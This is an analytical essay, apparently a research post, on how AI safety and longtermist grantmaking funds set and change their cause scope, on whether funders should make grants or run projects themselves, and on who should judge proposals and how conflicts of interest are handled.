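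A fund can limit itself to the overlap, as the Transformative AI Fund does. This keeps its purpose clear, but it still needs to know about both AI and pathogens to judge, for example, a plan for testing whether an AI system helps people make a pathogen. It also has to decide where the overlap ends. DNA screening also works against people who don't use AI, so one funder could call it AI safety and another ordinary biosecurity.

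### Can a small fund leave other causes to others?

Even if biosecurity deserves more money, it doesn't follow that every AI safety fund should provide some. Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all* that donors whose gifts are small compared with the size of a cause should give everything to a single cause. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* (2013) explains why. If you give your first $100 to one charity because it can do the most good with it, you should give it the second $100 too, unless the first gift changed which charity can do the most good, which $100 rarely does.

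When a charity has all the money it can use well, the next donors give to another, so donors as a group support many causes though each gives to only one. Funds can divide up causes in a similar way. If one specialises in AI and another in biosecurity, each needs only one set of experts, and a donor who wants to support both causes can give to both funds.

In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), two bloggers debate how donors should spread money across charities. Ozy thinks most individuals should each give to one charity, but that different people should choose different ones, so that a society of such donors wouldn't neglect scientific research altogether. Scott replies that Ozy has confused two reasons for spreading money: avoiding disaster, and funding the easiest opportunities in each cause before moving on. Only the second reason matters for small funds. They should consider whether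 the best projects in other causes already have money, not whether their own grants look balanced.

The larger a funder is, the less it can rely on others. Snowden finds that the best reasons for supporting several charities apply to large grantmaking institutions, not to typical individual donors. Coefficient similarly says that smaller donors may sensibly focus on one area, but that it gives enough money itself to run into diminishing returns. A fund that gives away $4 million is closer to an individual donor in this respect, unless its field is very small. If only three groups work on a problem, they might not be able to use $4 million.

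The argument for leaving other causes to other funds also fails when funds can't see each other's decisions. For example, ten funds might each have $1 million and agree that the best use of money is to fill a $2 million gap in AI safety. If they decide one after another and publish their grants, the first two fill the gap and the other eight fund other causes. If they all decide in the same month, they may put all $10 million into AI safety and leave nothing for biosecurity.

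Shared opinions can also leave some causes underfunded. Funds whose managers read the same forums and ask the same advisers will tend to prefer the same cause, and each may assume that somebody else is funding the others. One dominant funder may prevent this by filling the gaps, but then everyone depends on its judgement, and a cause it stops funding could lose most of its money at once.

Applicants can also struggle to find funding in a cause that has plenty of money. A biosecurity funder that makes grants of $5 million may turn down someone who needs $25,000 for a first experiment. Two narrow funds might each expect the other to pay for a project on AI and biosecurity. In these cases, a small fund could do a lot of good by making a modest exception to its scope, such as accepting projects that a specialist funder has checked but finds too small to support.

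Finally, a narrow fund's grants may change what other funders spend their money on. The ARM Fund supports only AI safety, but it told donors that some of its applicants would probably also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which could support biosecurity as well. If the ARM Fund paid for one of these applicants' projects, the Long-Term Future Fund would have more money left for other grants. A donor who gave the ARM Fund $10,000 for AI safety might therefore have indirectly paid for some biosecurity work.

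## How have funders' scopes changed, and why?

The larger funders have mostly narrowed their scope, even though fund managers keep meeting people with good projects just outside it and so have many chances to widen it and few to narrow it. The Long-Term Future Fund could support almost anything that might affect the distant future, but it ended up paying mainly for work on AI. Longview Philanthropy is closing a fund that covered AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons together. Nonlinear, by contrast, started with AI safety and spread to other causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also added causes in 2026, but it gave each one a separate budget and separate evaluators.

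A fund's name, stated scope and grants can each change while the other two stay the same. Grants are the best evidence of what a fund supports, but they are the hardest of the three to track because someone has to sort hundreds of them by cause. Funds seldom publish such a breakdown, so outsiders have done most of the sorting.

### A broad fund that mostly paid for AI

The Long-Term Future Fund had three names in quick succession. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* proposed four funds, for global health, animal welfare, the effective altruism movement and the "Long-run future". Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, called the long-run fund "Far Future" when the four opened that February. It had become the Long-Term Future Fund by the time the Centre first reported donation figures. Its broad remit made sense within this set of four, because donors who cared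 about future generations had no other fund to choose.

Vaughan also explained why donors might want such a fund even though Open Philanthropy already gave far more money to similar work. The fund could support unusual or risky projects that Open Philanthropy might avoid because they could harm its reputation.

By late 2020, the fund promised in the first sentence of its page to make grants against global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics". A reader who had categorized the fund's grants objected to this wording in a public question-and-answer session. By his count, AI had received more than half of all the money, about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had received $114,000 in five grants. Forecasting had received 2.5 times as much as pandemics, and rationality training more than four times as much. He estimated that Open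 Philanthropy spent about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity.

The head of EA Funds agreed that unclear messaging had been a problem. In a survey, some donors were disappointed that the fund did nothing about climate change, and others were surprised by how much it did about AI. EA Funds edited the page and began offering a climate fund run by Founders Pledge. But he wanted to keep the mention of pandemics because, he said, few people applied for biosecurity grants and playing the subject down might discourage them. The reader doubted that waiting for applications would ever work in biosecurity, where the fund's usual applicants were scarce and the large organisations already had bigger funders.

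One of the fund's managers defended the wording on other grounds, arguing that if the next round brought an outstanding application for a new biosecurity organisation, most of the round's money might go to it, and a description based on past grants would not have prepared donors for that. It is reasonable to read a stated scope this way, as a list of what the fund may support rather than a forecast, but that reading becomes less useful to donors after several years without such an application.

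The later evidence is thinner. When a reader of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* asked for figures by cause, a manager had no good breakdown and didn't know what share of applications outside AI and biology the fund accepted. In *Does the Long Term Future Fund provide funding for anything*, an applicant reported finding no recent grants for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity. The applicant and several people they knew had applied for money for such projects, so a lack of applications couldn't be the whole explanation. The fund may have thought the proposals weak or lost interest in the subject, and a rejected applicant can't easily tell which.

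Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund still described its scope as broad and welcomed applications on pandemics, nuclear conflict and the long-term reform of institutions. Its grants could have narrowed towards AI without anyone deciding that they should. The fund relied on applications, many applicants worked on AI, and most of its managers had a background in AI. Each published round of grants would also have given biosecurity researchers another reason to apply elsewhere.

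### The AI-only spin-off

In December 2023 the fund's managers opened a second fund, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, for AI alone. It would support technical safety research and policy work, and train new people in both. The ARM Fund said it was starting then because AI had advanced quickly during 2023 and spending on safety had not kept up. It also said that AI companies could not be the only ones checking their own products, and that governments needed careful research before they could regulate well.

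The Long-Term Future Fund already paid for all of this, so these reasons don't explain why the managers needed another fund. Their stated wish to connect donors worried about AI with people working on the problem comes closer to explaining it. The new fund let donors who cared only about AI give to that cause alone.

The managers opened the new fund in the last week of December, before they had finished their preparations, so that American donors could give before the tax year ended. They asked supporters not to link to the site in public. Manifund found no later updates or grant announcements on the fund's website, and the fund currently pays only for projects that its own managers find. It did put about $2 million into the first round at Lightcone Commons, the joint funding venture that opened in 2026. The managers kept the older, broader fund open alongside the new one for more than two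 years.

### Why the managers left

Between 2017 and 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million. It was shrinking well before it closed. According to Manifund, it gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it recorded 20 grants worth $1.2 million.

The LTFF's managers announced its closure in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* gives one manager's reasons and warns that the other managers might not share all of them. In 2017 the fund was one of the few making grants for AI safety, but by 2026 several others were making many grants for research, policy and career changes. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons. The manager giving these reasons also thought that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to understand the field deeply.

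The remaining reason was friction with the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was legally responsible for its grants. Most grants caused the Centre no trouble, but many of those that most excited the writer did, because they went to individuals, companies or work close to political advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and could harm the reputation of the Centre and of effective altruism. Over time, the writer began to limit which grants to consider to those the Centre could handle. The writer thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

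Vaughan had presented the fund as a way to support projects that a more cautious institution might turn down. Nine years later, in this manager's view, the fund's host had become such an institution. The legal part of the problem is probably hard to avoid, because a charity that pays an individual or a company has to show that the money serves a charitable purpose.

The scope changed because the staff changed. The outgoing managers believed that the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team using the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned. EA Funds therefore set up a new fund, and its team chose its own scope. None of the reasons for the change was that AI matters more than other causes, or that the old scope was too wide. In the closing post, the difference in scope appears only in a footnote.

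### What the Transformative AI Fund covers

The new fund prioritizes technical AI safety and AI governance, including "post-AGI governance", the rules and institutions a society would need once AI could do most of the work people do. It also supports training and forecasting that help with these subjects.

EA Funds is also open to funding work outside catastrophic risk that affects how the arrival of advanced AI goes, such as work on digital sentience or "flourishing futures" (roughly, how to make a world with advanced AI good as well as safe). It expects to make few of these grants. Biosecurity and nuclear projects must overlap with AI "for now", which excludes, for example, a project to improve air filters in hospitals that the old fund could have paid for.

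The fund's stated scope has narrowed. Its old remit already included anything that made future generations more likely to flourish, so digital sentience and flourishing futures are not really additions, though applicants may find it easier to propose them now that they are named. The change in actual grantmaking could be very small, since a fund that already gave little to biosecurity loses few grants by excluding most of it.

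The narrower scope may be hard to reverse. Lowe Lundin, who runs the fund, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and EA Funds wanted his first colleague to know the AI field well enough to have independent views on it. These choices are sensible for an AI fund, but EA Funds gave its limited expertise as one reason for leaving out most biosecurity, and that reason will remain until it hires someone who knows the field.

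The fund keeps its predecessor's focus on small grants. It expects most grants to be under $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund could find no public record of any grant the fund had made. EA Funds has promised a first report before the end of the year. Until then, we can compare only the new fund's plans with the old fund's record.

### Longview's public fund

Longview Philanthropy opened the Longtermism Fund in August 2022 and later renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund. Under both names, the fund covered advanced AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Giving What We Can, which helped create the fund and wrote its early public reports, gives both names but doesn't explain the change. The old name referred to a philosophical view about the importance of the future, so the new one may have suited donors who worried about these risks but didn't hold that view.

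Longview Philanthropy is closing the fund. It explains in its public notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, that "running a public, cross-cause fund well requires sustained time and attention". Longview believes it is better placed to advise major donors.

The figures support this explanation. Over four years, more than 2,000 donors to the public fund financed about $3.5 million in grants, or less than $900,000 a year. Longview directed more than $75 million in 2025 alone, so the fund accounted for a little over 1% of the money it directed. Thousands of small donors still need reports and answers to their questions, while a single client of Longview's advisory service gives at least $1 million a year.

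Expertise was probably less of a problem for Longview than it would be for a small AI fund that wanted to add biosecurity. The managers of its cross-cause fund included two nuclear specialists and one AI specialist, whom Longview already employed for other work. The drawback Longview mentions is the attention the fund required. A cross-cause fund needs a good deal of attention even when the experts are already on staff, because someone has to decide how much each cause gets and explain the decision to donors who may care about only one of them.

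Longview still supports several causes, not just AI. It has given each cause its own fund and closed the fund that combined them. Manifund lists live pages for Longview's frontier AI and nuclear weapons policy funds, as well as a private digital minds fund that no longer has a page. Longview's private funds are for donors who give more than $100,000, so the change matters most to smaller donors.

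### The fund that added causes

SFF is the clearest example of a fund whose stated scope has widened. Its first round, in late 2019, distributed $2 million. Its mission, to support the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, has always been broad enough to include animals, but most of its money has gone to AI. An outside analyst sorted 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding in 2025 by cause, based on their websites. He estimated that AI received about $29.4 million of the $34.2 million, or 86%, while biosecurity received about $2.6 million and other global catastrophic risks only $161,000.

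The analyst made a low and a high estimate for each cause. For AI, the low estimate was 82%, counting only organisations he was confident worked mainly on AI. Adding the full grant of every organisation that did some AI work raised it to 89%. A rougher count, apparently for the 2024 round, puts AI at about $15 million of $19.4 million, or 77%. The analyst believes SFF used to give more to nuclear risk and general disaster preparedness, though he has not counted the earlier years as carefully.

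He also noticed that many organisations SFF had supported before had themselves turned to AI in the previous year or two. This makes a fund's scope harder to judge. If a fund gives money to a general disaster-research group every year and the group gradually moves its staff to AI, the fund's grants become AI grants even though the fund hasn't changed what it does.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced three new funding rounds, for climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The last of these covers technology that improves people's bodies and minds, particularly their intelligence. SFF said it wanted to expand its cause areas and support more types of organisation, and hoped to reach projects that might not have found support in earlier rounds.

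SFF also connected each theme with AI. AI might speed up clean energy or raise the demand for power, although SFF concedes that AI's present effect on the environment is tiny globally. How people treat animals might influence how future AI systems treat all sentient beings. Enhanced intelligence might help people keep pace with AI. The argument about animals depends on a long chain of guesses about how human laws and habits will shape AI systems. But SFF did not rely on these arguments. It accepted climate and animal projects with no connection to AI, and justified the animal round first of all by its confidence that animals are sentient.

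Each theme had an expected budget of $2–4 million and its own evaluators with relevant expertise, who alone would review its applications. SFF thus avoided the scoring errors likely when an AI specialist compares a carbon-capture company with an alignment laboratory, but it had no direct way to judge whether the best climate project was better than the next AI project. It had to decide that a cause deserved some money before setting the size of that cause's budget.

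The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also used a special round to focus more tightly on AI. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the 2024 round gave $4.1 million to work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms in AI chips that could help people check or restrict how others use the chips.

SFF expected to publish the results of its three new rounds by the end of November 2026 but had not done so as of November 1. If 86% of the $63.1 million recommended in the main round went to AI, as in 2025, and the three new rounds gave a total of $6–12 million to work unrelated to AI, AI's share of SFF's overall funding would fall to between 72% and 79%. The amount for AI would still rise from $29 million to about $54 million.

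The estimate could be wrong in either direction. SFF often gives more than it plans. Its 2024 main round distributed $19.9 million, compared with an estimate of $5–15 million. The 2026 main round also had a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, who may have different preferences from Jaan Tallinn, the sole funder before him. Nobody appears to have sorted that round's grants by cause yet.

SFF divided its evaluators into a Main Track, a Freedom Track for avoiding concentrations of power and a Fairness Track for helping people with little power. Manifund reports that the Freedom Track accounted for $31.2 million, against an expected $2–4 million. Evaluators in every track could recommend any application in the main round, so some of that money may have gone to ordinary AI safety research, and the total does not show whether SFF moved towards funding political freedom.

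Tallinn's priorities do not seem to have changed much. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Shapira, one of the main round's evaluators, told potential applicants that reducing the risk of extinction from AI was Tallinn's top priority. Shapira wanted people in that field to apply, so he had a reason to stress this, but the 2025 grants are consistent with what he said.

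### New names and a closed fund

Macroscopic, founded in 2019, was first called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and then Polaris Ventures. Manifund lists these names without dates or reasons, and they are weak evidence about scope. The word "Ventures" fits an organisation that invests in companies as well as making grants, but an organisation can start investing without changing the problems it works on.

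Macroscopic's current work spans several causes, from AI governance to animal welfare. In 2026 it also collaborated on Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, with around $10 million set aside. This is good evidence of what Macroscopic supports now, but showing that its scope has widened or narrowed would require a similar account of its grants from 2019 or 2020.

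Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still funds many causes. Its new name reflects its work for other donors rather than a change in causes. Within its work on catastrophic risks, it has one fund for AI and another, the GCR Opportunities Fund, that spans global catastrophic risks. In 2025 the AI fund made 189 recorded grants and the GCR Opportunities Fund made 43, and about a fifth of the money came from the GCR Opportunities Fund.

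For 2026 so far, the cross-cause fund's share is about 16%, with $46 million against the AI fund's $241 million. This doesn't establish a trend, because Coefficient's public database leaves out at least $240 million in known AI grants. Adding them would cut the share to under 10%, but the database may be missing cross-cause grants too. Past figures also change. In the second half of September 2026, the cross-cause fund's total for 2025 dropped from $97 million to $85 million. Manifund concluded that Coefficient sometimes changes a grant's date or category after publishing it, so a change of this size can come from bookkeeping.

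Coefficient also closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. By one reader's count, the fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. Coefficient said it would keep making important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. Another reader, who welcomed the closure, still expected at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

A forecasting project that applies to the AI fund now probably has to explain how its predictions help with AI. Before, a team whose website improved predictions about elections and wars could argue that better forecasting was valuable in itself. The Transformative AI Fund also treats forecasting as support for its work on AI safety and governance. Forecasters can still get money from both funders, but more of it is likely to go to questions about AI.

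### Which way do scopes move?

| Fund or funder | Name | Stated scope | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Settled in 2017 | Broad until it closed | More than half to AI by 2020, and mostly AI in its last years |
| Transformative AI Fund | New in 2026 | AI, with small exceptions | None public by 1 November 2026 |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Changed once | AI, pandemics and nuclear war throughout | Went to all three; the fund is closing |
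| SFF | Unchanged | Wider since 2026 | 86% to AI in 2025; results for the new causes pending |
| Macroscopic | Changed twice | Several causes now; earlier scope unclear | AI and animal welfare now; no count for earlier years |
| Coefficient Giving | Changed once | Many causes throughout; forecasting lost its own fund | Forecasting grants continue through other funds |

A fund's name is a poor guide to whether its scope has changed. The Emerging Challenges Fund kept its scope when it changed its name. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants moved towards AI without a change of name. The Transformative AI Fund is the only one of the three whose new name came with a clear change in stated scope, and its grants may still turn out to be much the same as before.

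Funds that cover several causes from a single budget have tended to narrow or close, while organisations have kept several causes by giving each its own budget. Longview closed its combined fund but still has separate ones for AI and nuclear weapons. EA Funds met the demand for climate grants by adding a climate fund. SFF widened its scope by opening separate rounds. Separate budgets let specialists judge the proposals they understand, and let donors or funders decide beforehand how much each cause receives. Nonlinear instead had one small team that moved between causes under a single budget.

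At least one funder, BlueDot Impact, may be an exception. According to Manifund, it began in 2022 by training people in AI safety. It now makes grants for biosecurity through the same programmes as for AI. It also publishes a list of projects it wants someone to start. In November 2026, all ten were about biosecurity, though BlueDot says AI projects will follow.

Few of the funders changed scope because they had revised their view of which cause matters most. The ARM Fund came closest, arguing that AI safety had fallen behind AI itself. SFF wanted more variety, Longview had too little attention to spare, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers wanted to do other work. The Transformative AI Fund lacked expertise in biosecurity and saw fewer opportunities there. These are the funders' own accounts, and an organisation may find it easier to blame a lack of time than to tell its grantees that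 their cause has become less important. But Longview's explanation fits the size of its fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did go on to the other work they described.

Half a dozen cases can't establish a general rule, and these are not independent. Moskovitz and Tallinn both fund SFF and Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz also funds Coefficient. The people who ran the Long-Term Future Fund also started the ARM Fund, and some of them now evaluate projects for Lightcone Commons alongside the head of the Transformative AI Fund. If a few of these people became more worried about AI, that alone could explain why several funds narrowed their scopes.

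All of the cases also come from the same few years, when AI advanced quickly and many of the available projects shifted toward it. That makes it impossible to separate the effects of a fund's age from those of the AI boom. Three new funds suggest that the boom may matter more, because they were devoted to AI from the start instead of narrowing to it over years. The Transformative AI Fund opened in August 2026, and the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin and a $5 million fund from the AI training company Mercor followed in mid-September.

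## Should a funder make grants or run projects?

Once a fund has chosen its causes, it can pay outsiders to do the work or employ people to do it. Manufacturers face the same choice when they decide whether to buy a part or make it. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production as well as economists said. He answered that buying costs more than the price, because the buyer also has to find suppliers, learn what they charge and negotiate a contract with each of them.

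A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is most useful when the buyer can't say in advance what it will want. A fund could write a one-page description of a weekly AI policy newsletter and pay an outside contractor to produce it. It would struggle to write a grant agreement for "whatever turns out to be most useful after the next big AI release", but it could give that job to an employee.

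Coase also asked why one big firm doesn't do everything. He thought that as a firm takes on more activities, especially dissimilar ones, it gets harder to manage and its managers make more mistakes about where to put people and money. A firm therefore tends to grow until the next activity would cost as much to organise internally as to buy. By this reasoning, Nonlinear's mix of a podcast, a hiring agency and emergency grants would have been harder to manage than three podcasts.

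In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) describes how he turned Coase's idea into testable predictions. He puts most weight on "asset specificity", the value an investment loses if its owner has to use it for something else. Suppose a fund pays for a database of AI accidents. A dozen teams might bid for the first contract. Three years later, the winner knows the data so well that no other team could take over cheaply, and its staff have skills that no other funder pays for. If the fund then wants something the agreement doesn't cover, either side can hold out for better terms, whereas a manager could settle the matter if both were part of one organisation.

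Williamson predicts that organisations will buy ordinary goods and services but do more work in-house as they and their suppliers come to depend more on each other. He reports that the theory had undergone more than 800 empirical tests by 2006, and that they broadly supported it.

His theory needs some adjustment for charities. He argues that outside suppliers have strong incentives because they keep what they earn. A nonprofit grantee has no owners to collect a profit, and it mainly wants another grant from its funder. If the funder can't easily measure results, it may renew funding for the grantee with the most persuasive reports. So buying has less of an advantage over employing people than it does in business, though outside organisations may still have expertise the funder lacks.

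Williamson argues that a funder can't get the benefits of both granting and running projects by taking over a good project and interfering only when that would help. He calls this "selective intervention" and says it fails because nobody can enforce the promises behind it. For example, a fund might absorb a small research team and promise to let its leader decide what the team works on. The fund now controls the budget and decides what counts as a good reason to interfere. When 500 applications arrive the next spring, it may ask the researchers to help read them.

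### Four ways to start a project

Requests for proposals (RFPs) and incubation fall between waiting for applications and doing the work in-house.

| | Open applications | RFP | Incubation | In-house project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable outside team | Must exist and apply with the idea | Must exist, but need not have had the idea | A capable founder is enough | Not needed |
| Funder's control | Chooses the project, then mostly watches | Also writes the brief | High at first, lower once the founder is independent | High throughout |
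| Management time | Reading applications and light checks | Writing the call, comparing bids, checking progress | Heavy until the founder takes over | Heavy throughout |
| Speed | Fast if a team is ready | Slower, because teams need time to bid | Slow if the funder has to find a founder | Fast if suitable staff are free, slow if not |
| Ease of stopping | Easy at the end of the grant | Easy at the end of the contract | Hard while the new group has no other money | Hard, because the funder has to dismiss or reassign staff |

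Nonlinear preferred requests for proposals (RFPs) because they can start work that nobody is doing yet. In its launch post, Kat Spartz (then Kat Woods) described the options of a foundation officer who wants such work done. The officer could start the project herself, but she already has a valuable job and might not be good at running a start-up. Persuading an existing organisation to change its plans would be awkward. If she publishes an RFP instead, she may hear from groups that didn't know a funder was interested and from individuals who find the idea exciting.

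EA Funds accepts that starting from the funder's own view of what should exist works well for ideas somebody has already had. It still keeps the Transformative AI Fund open to all applicants, because they may propose projects that no funder would think to request in an RFP. Both arguments can be right, since applicants won't propose projects they haven't thought of or assume nobody will fund.

The difference also shrinks as an RFP gets broader. Nonlinear's post gives examples from global health. A call for ways to reduce malaria in Uganda lets applicants choose the method, so it is close to an open application with a theme. A call to hand out 10,000 bednets in one district is more like buying a service. An AI safety funder can write a narrow call if it knows exactly which tool is missing, but should probably write a broad one if it knows only that a problem is neglected.

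Nonlinear also claimed that an RFP always takes less management time than doing the work in-house, because the funder may check on the winner only once a month or once a year. That is probably true when the funder can describe the work clearly. With exploratory research, the funder may have to renegotiate the brief several times, on top of writing the call and interviewing bidders.

Sometimes no capable team exists to fund. EA Funds thinks the field has many programmes for training people but too few for starting organisations. It points out that the number of people willing to found an organisation isn't fixed, since most of them have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. A funder that reliably offers early money may therefore get more founders without running anything itself. Quick decisions also help, because an applicant who can't wait may start a PhD or take a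 secure job.

Once a funder has made a grant, its main means of control is money. The Center on Long-Term Risk does its own research on suffering risks, and its *CLR Fund* has made 46 grants to outside people and organisations since 2018. In 2019, a team of four asked the fund for $75,000 to model cooperation in races to build AI. Some reviewers doubted the method, and the team seemed to make less use of criticism than other grantees did. The fund gave the team $20,000 and encouraged it to consider other lines of research, whereas an employer could have told it to switch.

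Short grants make it easy for a funder to end its support. The same fund paid the researcher Samuel Martin £12,000 for three months, then renewed the grant twice, at £24,000 for six months each time. The fund could have stopped paying him at either renewal.

The fund has also used grants to pay people who work elsewhere. In 2019 it paid $81,503 to free the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed from teaching for a year. In 2024 it gave one person about $3,000 and another about £3,200 for joint projects with the Center's staff, so the Center could see their work before they joined as fellows. When a former employee, Kaj Sotala, wanted to continue research that differed from the Center's priorities, the fund gave him about $50,000 because it thought a grant was more suitable than a job.

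### A worked example

A hypothetical fund wants a project done that needs a $200,000 grant. If a capable outside team runs it, the project has a 50% chance of producing $1 million of value, so the grant is worth $500,000 on average, or $300,000 after subtracting its cost.

If the fund waits for applications, it has a 20% chance of finding a team and spends $10,000 on staff time. If it issues a request for proposals, it has a 50% chance but spends $30,000 on staff time. If the fund runs the project itself, it needs no outside team and spends the same $200,000. But its staff are less experienced, so the chance of success is 35%. Running the project also keeps them from making grants that would have been worth $250,000.

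| Method | Expected value after the $200,000 budget | Staff time or lost grantmaking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open applications | 20% × $300,000 = $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| RFP | 50% × $300,000 = $150,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| In-house, ignoring lost grantmaking | 35% × $1 million − $200,000 = $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| In-house, counting lost grantmaking | $150,000 | $250,000 | −$100,000 |

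The result depends on the value of the lost grantmaking. If that value is below $30,000, the in-house project is the best of the three options, and if it is above $150,000, the project is worse than doing nothing. A loss of $250,000 would be realistic if the project took as much staff time as two more RFPs, which would have been worth $120,000 each, or $240,000 in total.

Even with the same 50% chance of success as an outside team, the in-house project would net $50,000 after subtracting the value of the lost grantmaking, which is less than the RFP would net. It would need a 57% chance to match the RFP, so the fund's staff would have to be better at the work than the specialists it could pay.

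The fund could instead hire someone new to run the project. If the $200,000 covered that person's salary, and supervising them reduced grantmaking by only $25,000, the project would net $125,000 and narrowly beat the RFP. The fund could also lose less grantmaking by incubating the project. If staff ran it for a quarter of its length and then handed it to an equally good founder, they would lose about $62,500 of grantmaking and the project would net $87,500.

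The fund can also try one method after another. Suppose the lost grantmaking is only $20,000, so that going straight to an in-house project nets $130,000. Issuing an RFP first, and doing the work in-house only if no team turns up, would net $185,000 on average, because half the time the fund would get the better outside team. However, the delay could make a project worthless if its purpose is to inform a vote on a particular law.

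These figures assume that the fund can recognise a capable team when one applies. That depends on who reads the proposals.

### Who should judge the proposals?

The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, training or policy work. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's lead argues that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with technical work and the difficulties of building an organisation. Unless they already have many years of experience, they rarely understand an area well enough to back a promising idea that others miss or look down on.

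The lead also thinks full-time grantmakers find it hard to change course, because they have made commitments to the community and have to seek out information that people doing the work can't avoid. The lead therefore doubts that a shortage of evaluation time is the main limit on how well the field could spend billions of dollars, and would rather improve the field's ability to notice and act on neglected ideas.

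EA Funds planned a full-time team for the replacement fund. Besides the head, Lowe Lundin, it planned to hire an associate who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking, and someone to run operations across all of its funds. It is following the example of its Animal Welfare Fund, which set an ambitious strategy and raised a lot of money. EA Funds believes this happened mainly because Karolina Sarek took over full-time and hired a strong team. That is some evidence that a full-time head helps a fund grow, but it doesn't show that the fund chose better grants.

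EA Funds also expects that full-time staff will answer applicants faster, and it has promised to publish figures on response times. Speed should be easier to compare than the quality of grant decisions, because a grant to an unusual project may take years to show results, and most such grants fail even at a good fund.

The two positions partly overlap. The outgoing lead, who planned to advise the new fund, accepts that dedicated staff help when there are many small grants to handle. Lundin has co-founded an organisation and run a consultancy, and EA Funds wanted his associate to know the field too. Full-time staff who come from the field start with practical knowledge, but it may go out of date quickly because AI has been changing so fast. A fund could have full-time staff run the process and pay practitioners to review the applications they understand best.

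*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* is by an anonymous grantmaker who has worked unpaid for seven years to reduce AI risk and now directs a private donor's money through Lightcone Commons. The grantmaker would rather fund people they have seen do good work than people with good applications, and often helps incubate their projects after funding them.

The same author is mostly not interested in funding evaluations (tests of what AI models can do), interpretability (research on how they work inside) or control (methods for limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do). The author thinks that none of these would solve the problem of an AI system far more capable than people, and that some could make things worse. A generalist would be less likely to dismiss so much of the field, but also less likely to back an idea that most experts reject.

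A commenter on that post warned that grantmakers who look for neglected projects and ignore other funders' opinions will tend to overrate the projects they choose, because some are neglected for reasons the grantmakers have missed. The commenter added that grantmakers who defer too much will repeat other funders' mistakes and count the same opinion twice, and saw no simple rule for how much to defer.

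### When a funder competes with its applicants

People who work on AI safety and also judge grants often know the applicants, and sometimes compete with them. This conflict of interest is worse when the funder also runs projects. Suppose a fund runs a training course in AI safety, and another group asks it for money to start a rival course. The application describes the group's curriculum, costs and staff. The fund could copy the curriculum, hire the teachers, or reject the application to protect its own course. Even if the fund's staff are fair, the applicant can't verify that.

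Applicants who worry about this may withhold their best ideas or apply elsewhere, leaving the fund with worse proposals. Nonlinear's plans could have caused this problem. Spartz wanted to ask existing organisations what they thought someone should do, then vet the ideas before "launching any of them". An organisation that suggested an idea could not have known whether Nonlinear would pay for the work, invite others to bid or do it itself.

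The Center on Long-Term Risk forbids its fund to make grants to the Center or its affiliated projects, which deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. Donors who want to support the Center's own research have to give separately. The fund's managers can still prefer outside research that helps the Center. In 2021 the fund gave $251,060 to a University of Michigan project, partly because the resulting publications might complement the Center's own work. Donors who share the Center's aims may want that, but the ban doesn't make the fund neutral between research programmes.

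The fund also discloses some conflicts of interest. When two former employees received scholarships, it reported that two of the three managers had worked with each of them and that the third also supported the grants. The third manager's support is somewhat reassuring, but the fund currently decides by simple majority, so that manager could not have blocked either grant alone. A stricter rule would allow only managers without a conflict to vote.

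Lightcone Commons waived its usual 5% fee on money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which would have come to about $100,000. It did so to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, because Oliver Habryka, who had started Lightcone Commons, was also one of the fund's managers. A commenter welcomed this but thought bias in choosing grantees mattered more than fees, arguing that the field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

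The anonymous grantmaker doesn't consider friendship or past collaboration with an applicant a serious problem, but won't fund romantic partners or people who might become partners. The grantmaker reasons that people doing good work on AI risk tend to become collaborators and then friends, which gives the grantmaker longer to observe their skill and character. But friendship can also make a grantmaker less impartial. A fund can limit this bias and still use what the grantmaker knows by asking them for a written opinion and having someone else decide.

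Few of these measures help when a funder has to choose between its own project and an outsider's. In that case, it could ask outside reviewers to score both against the same criteria, or give the in-house project a separate budget and board. It could also publish its plans before inviting applications, so that applicants know where they might compete with it. A fund with two or three staff will find it hard to have different people read applications and run projects, so it may do better not to accept applications in the areas where it does its own work.

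### What US law allows

Coase noticed that a sales tax applies to purchases but not to work done inside a firm, so it gives firms a reason to grow. Charity law can influence funders in a similar way. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, US tax law presumes that a charitable organisation is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. (The IRS is the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority.)

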